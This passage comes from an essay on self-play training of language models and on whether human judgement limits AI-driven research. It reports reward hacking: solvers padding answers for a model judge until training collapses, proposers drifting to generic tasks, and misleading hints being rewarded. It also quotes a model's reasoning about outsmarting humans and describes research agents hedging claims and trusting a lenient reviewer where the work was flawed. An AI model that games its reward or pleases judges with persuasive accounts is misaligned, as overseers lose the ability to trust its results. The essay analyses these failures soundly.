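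The solver gets a point for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's several attempts at the task that succeed, except that it gets nothing if they all succeed or all fail. This reward is highest for tasks that the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty.

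This practice raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests by 10.9 points, although every practice task was about code. A version already specialised in coding gained 15.2 points. On mathematics and coding combined, the system scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. These tests have right answers, so there is little doubt that the model improved.

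Python checks only the answer, though, not how the solver reached it. A version based on Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote disturbing reasoning. In an example that Yu and colleagues quote, the stated aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

R-Zero, also from 2025, checks answers without Python. The solver answers each question several times, and its most frequent answer counts as correct. According to *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), R-Zero's solver practises on questions it gets right only some of the time, and the proposer loses reward for questions that repeat the wording of others in the same batch.

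If the solver usually makes the same mistake, this method trains it to make that mistake more often. Brown's coin-flip question could also pass as a good one. If the solver answers "heads" in five of eight attempts, the method treats "heads" as the correct answer, and the question appears moderately difficult.

In many practical tasks, such as tidying a kitchen or splitting a bill, an assistant has to leave things in the right state rather than give a single answer. Someone usually has to write a separate test for each such task. Preparing the data for AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, took five months of human work.

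*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026), the latest system in this line, avoids most of that work. Its proposer acts inside the simulation. It looks around, carries out a task of its own, such as washing an apple and putting it in the fridge, and then describes the task. The program saves the final state. The solver starts from the same initial state, is given only the description, and succeeds if it ends in a matching final state. The proposer can only set tasks it has just completed, so every task is possible.

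The proposer can also save intermediate states as checkpoints, such as the point when the apple was clean. A solver that fails the whole task gets partial credit equal to the share of checkpoints it reached. This helps because the solver learns from differences between the scores of several attempts at the same task. If it succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that eight attempts all fail, and without partial credit it would learn nothing from them.

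If a share p of the solver's attempts succeed, the proposer earns 1 − |2p − 1|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The table compares this with the reward in Absolute Zero, assuming eight attempts in both cases:

| Successes in eight attempts | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Proposer's difficulty reward in Explorer-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
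| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues tested the trained solvers in AppWorld and in two text-based simulations, a household called ALFWorld and a science laboratory called ScienceWorld. Each simulation's own rules decided whether a task had succeeded. The percentages of tasks completed were:

| | Before training | R-Zero's method | Explorer-Zero | Training on human-written tasks |
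|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 17.1 | 24.3 | 85.1 | 95.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 7.0 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 49.6 |
| AppWorld (larger model) | 25.2 | 47.3 | 59.7 | 62.7 |

Self-play came fairly close to matching training on human-written tasks. A model trained first with self-play and then on the human-written tasks did better than with either alone, completing 63.3% of tasks in ScienceWorld and 69.2% in AppWorld.

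None of these systems rewards the proposer for setting a task that is worth doing. In Absolute Zero, the proposer would earn nearly the full reward for a program that multiplies two 30-digit numbers if the solver very occasionally got the product right. Explorer-Zero adds a bonus for each checkpoint and each type of action the proposer uses, which could lead it to pad its tasks with irrelevant steps. When Liu and colleagues checked for padding in AppWorld, they found that a larger share of the proposer's steps contributed to the final task with checkpoints than without them. But a task with no irrelevant steps can still be pointless, such as moving every mug in the kitchen one shelf up.

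### Marking with the source document at hand

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to tasks with no single right answer, such as explaining an event, making a plan or writing a piece of text. It starts with three copies of the same model, trains one as the proposer and another as the solver, and leaves the third, the judge, unchanged.

Suppose the proposer receives a Wikipedia article about a bridge. It searches for related articles and then might ask why the bridge cost so much more than planned. The judge reads the source material and writes a rubric, which might require the answer to name the engineer, give the final cost and explain the delay. The solver sees only the question and has to search Wikipedia for the answer. The judge then checks the solver's answer against each criterion, and the score is the share of criteria met.

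For each task, the solver writes eight answers. If their average score is g, the proposer's reward for difficulty is

max(0, 1 − |g − 0.5|/0.5).

An average of 0.5 therefore earns a reward of 1, an average of 0.3 earns 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, and an average of 0.9 earns 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. After training on this reward, the proposer writes a new set of tasks, and the solver completes the round by practising on those with averages between 0.2 and 0.8.

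The formula can reward tasks from which the solver learns nothing. Suppose a rubric has four criteria, two that every answer meets and two that no answer meets because they concern details nobody would think to include. Every answer then scores 0.5, so the proposer earns the maximum reward, but the solver has no better or worse answers to learn from. Chu and colleagues avoid this problem in J-Zero by having the solver practise on the tasks where its scores vary most.

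A judge no better than the untrained solver can still teach it, because the judge has read the article and the solver hasn't. It is also much easier to check whether an answer gives the cost of a bridge than to find out the cost and explain it.

After three rounds, Kwan and colleagues compared SCOPE with ordinary training on about 9,000 curated prompts, for which stronger models had supplied rubrics. The scores below are averages over eight open-ended tests, followed by the scores on the one test of creative writing:

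| | Before training | After SCOPE | After training on curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all eight tests | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, all eight tests | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, all eight tests | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, creative writing | 8.5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, creative writing | 24.9 | 28.4 | 21.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, creative writing | 14.8 | 18.7 | 12.8 |

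Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded all of these tests. It may favor some of the same features in answers as the training judge, so part of the gain may come from learning what model judges score highly. The scores also don't measure whether an answer would be new to a human reader.

There is better evidence that the solver learned something useful. On seven further tests of short questions with known answers, where the grader had much less room for error, the three models gained 7.8 to 13.8 points on average. Kwan and colleagues also combined the searches of an early solver with the answers of a later one, and the other way round. Both changes improved the results. Better searching mattered more than better use of the evidence on questions that required several linked facts, but less on simple ones.

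All three models are small, though, and the strongest gained the least. Some of the improvement in the first round may also have come from learning to use the search tool, much as GPT-3.5 mainly learned to follow the rules of Deal or No Deal.

The creative-writing scores need more caution. Kwan and colleagues suggest that practice with documents built skills that carried over to fiction and other creative work. But writing was one of the four types of practice task, and when they left it out, Qwen3-8B scored 20.3 on creative writing, down from 24.9 before training. So the gain seems to depend on practising writing, with a model judge marking the results. The curated prompts came from a project on research assistants, so their small effect on creative writing isn't surprising.

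### What happens without the safeguards

Both the proposer and the solver can exploit SCOPE's judge, so Kwan and colleagues added two safeguards. The judge rejects tasks that are unrelated to the source article or whose subject is unclear. Answers longer than 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) lose part of their score. An answer of 1,536 tokens keeps 52.5%, and one of 2,048 tokens or more keeps 5%.

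The researchers then removed one safeguard at a time while training Qwen3-8B. Without the check on tasks, the proposer drifted towards generic requests that ignored the article but still led to middling scores. Without the length penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to score them higher. The solver eventually cut its reasoning short to leave more room for the answer, and training collapsed.

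| | Average on the eight tests after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 43.1 |
| No check on tasks | 37.4 |
| No length penalty | 32.8 |
| Before any training | 37.7 |

All three versions did about equally well in the first two rounds, so a shorter experiment would have missed both problems. Researchers could write a rule against model judges' bias towards long answers because they already knew about it. An unknown bias might take just as long to show up, with no rule to stop it.

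The proposer also has to keep learning. When Kwan and colleagues stopped training it after the first round, the solver's average on the eight tests rose only from 39.7 to 40.5 over the next two rounds, compared with 43.1 when the proposer kept training. By the end, the solver was scoring 0.71 on the untrained proposer's tasks, so they had become too easy. The score stayed close to 0.5 when training continued.

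The quality of the judge mattered more for writing the rubrics than for marking the answers. Kwan and colleagues varied the size of the model doing each job from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, while an 8-billion-parameter model did the other. Changing the model that marked the answers changed the average score on the eight tests by at most 0.7 points. Using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics lowered the average by 2.8 points, while using a 32-billion-parameter model raised it by 0.5. The smallest model often left the article's facts out of its rubrics, so any answer on the right topic would pass. Rubrics from the larger models required specific dates, sums of money and names.

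A rubric of this kind makes an open-ended task much like an exam, with answers taken from a Wikipedia article that people wrote. A solver can't easily earn the reward by bluffing, but it also gets no credit for a good idea that the rubric doesn't mention. A task such as writing a short story has no article to supply the answers.

### Learning from hints

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge during training. Three of the researchers had also worked on R-Zero. The proposer writes a request together with a short hint. If the request is for a resignation email, the hint might be to thank the manager for particular experiences. The solver writes one answer without the hint and another with it.

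Training then shows the solver only the request and raises the probability of the answer it wrote with the hint relative to the other answer. The aim is for the solver to do without hints what it could previously do only with them.

The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the solver's behaviour. Let a₁ to a_T be the tokens of the answer written without the hint. The reward is based on the average

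δ = (1/T) × the sum over all T tokens of [ln P(aₜ without the hint) − ln P(aₜ with the hint)],

where each probability takes the request and the earlier tokens into account. Suppose the answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 without the hint and 0.25, 0.1 and 0.9 with it. Then δ = (ln 2 + ln 4 + 0)/3, or about 0.69. The pairs of answers that Huang and colleagues used for training had much smaller values, averaging around 0.05, which means that the hint made a typical token about 5% less likely.

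The proposer's reward falls by 0.03 for every 100 characters a hint runs past 200. It also falls by the fraction of the batch made up of similarly worded requests. These penalties stop the proposer from earning a high reward by writing very long hints or repeating the same request.

### Would a misleading hint earn a reward too?

Huang and colleagues argue that δ is large only if the request is difficult and the hint supplies something the solver was missing. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it measures how far the hint moves the solver away from its first answer, not whether the second answer is better. Suppose the solver is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.99. If a hint that the capital has moved to Lyon lowers that probability to 0.5, δ is ln(0.99/0.5), or 0.68. The proposer receives a good reward even though the request was easy and the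 hint was false. If the solver then answers "Lyon", training treats that as the better answer.

Some features of the system make this less likely. The instructions ask the proposer for a hint that helps, and a language model will usually write sensible ones at first. Before training the solver, Huang and colleagues also discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because they suspect those hints often give the answer away. They also remove answers that are repetitive or far longer than the original. But none of these filters checks which answer is better, so a mildly bad hint with a small effect would pass them all.

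The proposer also still gets the highest reward for the pairs that the filter discards. The typical value of δ rose over two rounds. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposer was producing more demanding requests and better hints as the solver improved, but δ would also have risen if the hints had become more disruptive without becoming more useful.

The paper's own comparison suggests that pairs with larger shifts don't make better training data. Training Qwen3-8B on the half of the pairs with smaller shifts raised its average over seven scores from 34.0 to 35.0. Training on the other half left the average at 34.0, although the conversation score rose slightly more than it did with the smaller shifts.

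The gains from the full method were also small:

| | Before training | R-Zero | G-Zero, one round | G-Zero, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average of seven scores | 34.0 | 32.6 | 35.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, conversation | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of seven scores | 42.8 | 40.9 | 43.1 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, conversation | 24.1 | 21.7 | 23.9 | 27.9 |

Six of the seven scores come from mathematics problems or from instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Only the conversation test is open-ended. In it, a large Qwen model compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, so again no person judged the results or whether they contained anything new. After two rounds, Llama had improved and Qwen had got slightly worse.

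G-Zero's best result for Qwen was in mathematics. Qwen's score on the 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students, rose from 7.2% to 12.4%, although most of the practice requests were for advice, writing and other things that no program can check. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain is about one and a half problems. R-Zero raised the score to 13.3% but made Qwen worse at following instructions, whereas G-Zero did not.

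### What the theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of G-Zero. Suppose the quality of an answer depends on d features. If the solver trains on roughly d²/ε² pairs, then after at least one of the rounds it will fall short of the best achievable model by no more than about

ε + √η.

ε is the margin of error the trainer will accept. Halving it requires four times as many pairs. η measures the harm done by pairs in which the answer written with the hint was worse. The "best achievable" model is the one with the highest quality after subtracting a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

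The proof needs several assumptions:

- **One standard of quality.** Every answer has a true score, which is a weighted sum of its features, and preferences between answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Readers whose tastes really differ don't fit this description.
- **Broad coverage.** The proposer's requests have to cover everything people will later ask for, and they have to bring out whatever the solver still needs to learn.
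- **Few harmful pairs.** The theorem allows any value of η, but it is only useful if η is small.

The theorem can't resolve the objection about misleading hints, because its last assumption takes the quality of the hints as given. If many hints lead to worse answers, η is large and the guarantee is weak. Someone would have to measure how often the answers written with hints are better, and for open-ended requests that again requires a judge.

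The guarantee also covers only the best round and doesn't identify which one that is, so a trainer would have to test the models from every round to find it. The theorem doesn't cover the training method used in the experiments, which was modified to adjust for answer length.

### Gains that fade

AlphaGo Zero kept improving over millions of games. Kwan and colleagues ran SCOPE for three further rounds on Qwen3-8B, and it also kept improving, but by less each time:

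| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the eight tests | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| Creative writing | 24.9 | 26.5 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 30.3 |

From the third round on, each gain was roughly two-thirds of the one before. If that continued, the average would level off at about 45.6. Six rounds are too few to be confident of this, but there is no sign in the figures that the gains were about to start growing.

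Yu and colleagues report a similar pattern in mathematics. They repeatedly trained two models on answers the models had produced. By the third round, the smaller model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds helped little and sometimes made the models worse, which the researchers attribute to mistakes accumulating in the models' answers. Neither model set itself open-ended tasks, so the result bears only indirectly on SCOPE and G-Zero. But such mistakes should be harder to catch in open-ended work, where no one can look up the right answer.

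Chu and colleagues believe that a judge that never changes is part of the problem. Once the solver's answers are better than any distinction the judge can draw, its scores no longer show the solver how to improve. In J-Zero, they therefore train the judge as well. To avoid reinforcing its existing biases, they don't use its own verdicts for this. It learns from pairs of answers that they rank by how the models produced them:

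- The solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has practised answering.
- An answer that the models build up by splitting the task into parts and solving each one counts as better than an answer written in a single attempt.

The J-Zero paper reports that J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero began to decline after two. This is the best evidence so far that such a decline can be delayed. On three tests of tasks that no program can check, J-Zero outscored the alternatives by an average of 8.0 points.

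Both rankings are rules of thumb. Splitting up a task probably improves a report on the causes of a war, but a short story assembled from separately written scenes might be more complete and still be worse, because the scenes don't build on one another. The judge would then learn to prefer the worse story, and the solver would learn to write it. J-Zero also begins with an existing reward model, so its judge doesn't have to learn from scratch what a good answer looks like.

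### Running out of different tasks

A proposer might also keep setting the same few kinds of task. Yu and colleagues expect this in open-ended work because a model tends to produce its most probable outputs. The proposer would set neat, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor or a paradox.

The *Vendi score* measures the variety of a collection of tasks by estimating how many really different items it contains. A thousand copies of one task score 1, and a thousand completely unrelated tasks score 1,000. In one comparison, several models each invented 1,000 tasks without being given any examples. DeepSeek-V4 scored highest, at 12.0, followed by GPT-5.5 at 11.1. A collection of just 175 tasks written by people scored 20.0.

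When the proposer could draw on that whole collection, the score of its 1,000 tasks rose to 29.1, so human examples helped a good deal, and the proposer went beyond them. But this experiment compared ways of prompting a model, not successive rounds of training. It suggests that self-play without examples starts from a narrow range of tasks, but doesn't show whether that range narrows further with training.

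SCOPE directly observed that, without a check on tasks, the proposer's requests narrowed to a small range during training and the solver's performance fell. The check required each task to concern a particular Wikipedia article, so the variety of articles limited how repetitive the tasks could become.

R-Zero, G-Zero and J-Zero penalize the proposer for repetition, which they measure by how many words and phrases two tasks share. This works against near-copies but can miss paraphrases. For example, requests for "a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper" and "a tale of a solitary man who tends a lamp on a rock" would count as different tasks because they share hardly any words.

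## Will human judgement remain the slow step?

Slow judges can delay a system's training if it needs their verdicts to improve. They can also cause delay after training, because someone still has to decide which results to believe, publish or use. This later delay can be long even if training needed no human verdicts, and in 2026 it became easy to see in mathematics and software.

### Hundreds of proofs in one day

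In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, largely the work of an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The release is an example of a machine producing research faster than people can assess it, whether or not self-play helped to train the model.

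A proof checker did part of the assessment. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The other results were less certain to be correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error, and also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious.

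A proof that passes Lean's check can still leave doubts, because Lean only confirms that it proves the formal statement in the code. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does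 not add up*.

A similar difficulty arose with a 1,147-page manuscript on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. OpenAI announced the result in late October and let a committee of five physicists decide when to release the proof. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post by a fierce critic of OpenAI, says the committee's published assessments mostly check that the Lean code matches the claims in words. The critic objects to the claims themselves. OpenAI described one part as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, but the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. A proof checker can't settle this kind of dispute, because both sides could accept the proof and still disagree about whether it deserves that description.

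A correct proof also isn't necessarily new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, explained that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. The episode embarrassed OpenAI, but GPT-5 had searched the literature well, which suggests that a language model could help judges check whether a result is new.

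Judging whether the papers are worth reading is harder to delegate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and found seven relevant, one of which had been checked in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems, found the paper unintelligible and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its answer, which came immediately, called at least one of the prominent results a hallucination. Someone would still have to read the proof to find out whether that answer was right.

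One expert would need more than four years to read all 722 manuscripts, at the 12 hours per paper assumed earlier. If the roughly 8,000 mathematicians who had signed a statement criticising the Navier–Stokes announcement divided the work, each would read for about an hour. The total amount of reading is therefore a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who can judge any given paper, and a claim about a famous problem can take them months or years. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted called the release the start of a process.

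However, people had already made some of the judgements before the model started. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the release covered 90 of the 500 top open problems on one list. Mathematicians had decided over many years that these problems were worth solving, so nobody had to read a proof to know the question was interesting. The textbook list that guided the theory-building program of Tsoukalas and colleagues saved time in the same way.

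This saving has limits. *Slopocalypse*, a post on the same critical blog, argues that solving open problems is only a proxy for the new understanding that mathematicians really want. The list of famous problems could also run out, and then someone would have to propose new ones, which may already be happening. Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the model did pose them, no one had judged those questions beforehand.

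### What one company did with the extra code

Software developers face the same problem in their daily work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026, the average developer was writing about twice as many as in early 2025, and AI contributed to around 90% of them.

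| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment rose by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 0.21/0.39). The number of reviewers grew by a similar factor, so each reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before. Approvals without a comment and automated reviews accounted for nearly all the extra reviewing, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

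Judgement was no longer the slow step for those pull requests, because the company had stopped requiring it. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes than before, so perhaps much of the lost review hadn't been doing any good. However, He and colleagues are more cautious. They see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

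It is also unclear whether AI-written code takes longer to judge. At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from five coding agents went through faster on average than those written by people. This is probably because agents often get well-defined jobs, such as updating documentation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review, but He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds.

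Code also gets tested in ways that stories don't. If a change breaks a program, users will often notice even if reviewers missed it. A publisher that printed manuscripts without reading them would learn about the bad ones only from its readers.

### Two studies that failed

Reviewers at the software company mostly had to decide whether a change worked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can produce research that experts consider worth publishing. They took the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the language model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

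Both authors rejected the papers they reviewed, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled ones the authors had considered. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent tried a few signals that might reveal when a model is working on unfamiliar data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. The author who reviewed that paper called this "proof by example".

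The agents could consult model judges throughout. The main judge, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms overlapped a good deal with the authors', but it listed the fatal flaws beside many trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

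Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model that reliably judges research could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether their model was reliable, because both papers it judged were bad, and a judge that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Testing it would also require good papers, and experts would have to spend days on each one, which is why this experiment covered only two.

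There are too few papers to show much about how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way, but newer models may do better.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of its own laboratory, is more optimistic about the research but similarly has people judging it. It reports that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in its research organisation worked. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. These are the company's own figures, and the ratio of working days is hard to interpret because an agent's day may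 achieve much less than a person's, or much more.

### Letting a program score each attempt

In some parts of science, people don't have to judge each result. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better algorithms. A person supplies a first version and a program to score new versions. A language model writes new versions, the program scores them, and the better ones go into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

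The person's work doesn't grow with the number of attempts. Suppose she takes a 40-hour week to choose a problem and write the scoring program, and the system then tests 10,000 candidates. That is 14.4 seconds of her time per candidate, or about a seventh of a second if the system tests a million. Kirgis and colleagues list several other systems that work this way, including one by Karpathy that repeatedly edits the code for training a small language model and keeps the changes that improve a fixed score.

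These systems are the clearest exception to Premise 3. Fewer multiplications are better by definition, and a program can confirm that the answers are right, so there is little room for reward hacking. But someone had to know that multiplying tables of numbers faster would be useful. Nobody could write a similar scoring program for the research questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, because much of the task was working out what evidence would answer them.

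A field can also need fewer human verdicts than experts expect. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said that problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, were still too hard for AI, partly because training would need people to mark long proofs and "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". The following month, OpenAI reported that a general-purpose model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former medallists marked the final proofs, but the company had apparently found a way to train the model without expert feedback at every step. OpenAI didn't explain how, so it is hard to say whether the approach would work where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

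### How much faster could the whole project get?

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which people spend 20 judging the results, and AI makes the other work 100 times faster. A good screening program might also discard most results before anyone reads them, cutting the time people spend judging to two hours.

| | Judging | Everything else | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 hours | 80 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
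| Everything except judging is 100 times faster | 20 hours | 0.8 hours | 20.8 hours | 4.8 |
| Screening also cuts judging to a tenth | 2 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 36 |

This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much speeding up one part of a computer program speeds up the whole. Without screening, the project could never become more than five times faster, even if all the work other than judging took no time. At the 4.8-fold speed-up, judging would grow from 20% of the project's time to 96%. If AI-written results took 20% longer to judge, the speed-up without screening would fall from 4.8 to 4.0. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate in its own research to take up more and more of people's effort.

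The gain from screening depends on how many good results the screen throws away. Suppose it passes one result in ten to the judges. If it chose at random, it would lose 90% of the good results, and the project would yield only 3.6 times as many good results per hour as before, which is worse than having no screen. But the screen doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth using. If it lost half of the good results, the project would still yield 18 times as many per hour as before. It would break even if it lost about 87% of them.

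Counting results this way assumes they are all worth the same. Suppose a project produces 99 good results worth one point each and one breakthrough worth 1,000. Without screening, the project yields 1,099 points in 20.8 hours, or 53 an hour. If the screen discards only the breakthrough, the project yields 99 points in 2.8 hours, or 35 an hour, so screening makes it less productive despite being right about 99 of the 100 good results.

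This kind of mistake is plausible because a screening model trained on people's scores would probably reproduce any bias against novel work in those scores, such as the one Boudreau and colleagues seem to have found.

People could check the screen by reading a random sample of the results it rejects. Reading 1% of them would add only about 11 minutes to the project, and the speed-up would still be 34-fold. If the screen often discarded good work, the judges would soon notice. But if each project contained one breakthrough and the screen always discarded it, a 1% sample would have only a 1% chance of including it, so the judges would need about 100 projects on average to find the first one. The most harmful mistakes may be rare ones like this, which random checks are slow to catch.

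### Learning from what happens

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think researchers should rely much less on people's verdicts. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a reward should come from the consequences of an action in the world. Someone who rates a cake recipe without baking it is only guessing how the cake will taste. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits what a system can discover, because the system can't learn to prefer something its raters undervalue.

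A health assistant could instead learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. People would still give feedback, but often on results they had experienced, such as the taste of a cake they had eaten. Users could also choose which measurements count, so the assistant would be rewarded differently for helping someone who asked to get fitter than for helping someone who asked to sleep better. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

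There is good evidence that prejudgement can mislead, since reviewers of research ideas overrated the machine's proposals until other researchers had carried them out.

But it is hard to say which consequence should determine a poem's score. A trainer could count copies sold, readers who finish the poem, or readers who can still recite a line a year later. A system that maximized sales might write greeting cards, and one that maximized recall might write advertising jingles. Choosing among these measures requires a view of what poetry is for, so the disagreement between judges becomes a disagreement about what to measure. Silver and Sutton could reply that users can correct a bad measure when they see what it produces. That is reasonable for a fitness plan, where a user knows within weeks whether she feels better, but a reader who has only seen jingles may not realize that the measure needs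 correcting.

A natural way to measure a theorem's consequences is to count how often later work uses it. That use can take a very long time to appear, as with Euler's theorem about remainders. Gangloff's results suggest that a trainer might not need to wait for it, except when judging new definitions.

Experiments also take time. If a system has to see the result of one attempt before it makes the next, then in ten years it can make about 3,650 attempts if each result takes a day, 120 if each takes a month, and two if each takes five years. Silver and Sutton accept that trials of a new drug can't finish overnight, and they suggest that such delays might usefully slow a system's self-improvement. To that extent, they agree that self-play outside closed games will be slow.

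Real consequences are noisy, too. Suppose better advice from a health assistant would raise the share of users who sleep well from 50% to 52%. The developer would have to give the old advice to about 9,800 people and the new advice to another 9,800 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A popular app could do this in a week, but a government that wants to compare two pension systems has only one country to try them in.

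### Keeping people as the main judges

Hughes and colleagues want human observers to keep priority over all others. The October manuscripts show what this might require. If specialists can't follow a paper, it won't help them predict or understand the next one, so a series of such papers isn't learnable for them, even if its theorems are true. On this view, a system should earn less for a proof nobody can read than for one that teaches its readers something. OpenAI seems to accept part of this. It has promised clearer writing and better citations in future releases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

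Silver and Sutton would object that rewarding only what people can follow still limits what a system can discover. The 48-multiplication method works whether or not anyone understands why, and such a rule might have excluded it. Some of AlphaGo's best moves also looked wrong to professionals when it played them.

This objection is strong where something other than a person can confirm the result, as the rules of Go and the scoring program in AlphaEvolve do. It is much weaker for a novel, because it's hard to see what could show that a book is good if no reader can understand it. Giving priority to human judgement may therefore hold engineering back considerably while having little effect on fiction.

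People could also remain the final judges without reading everything, if the system wrote a short explanation of each result and they judged the explanations. But the system would then learn to write explanations that people like, and a persuasive account of a dull or mistaken result would be rated as highly as an honest account of a good one. Someone would still have to check a sample of the explanations against the full work.

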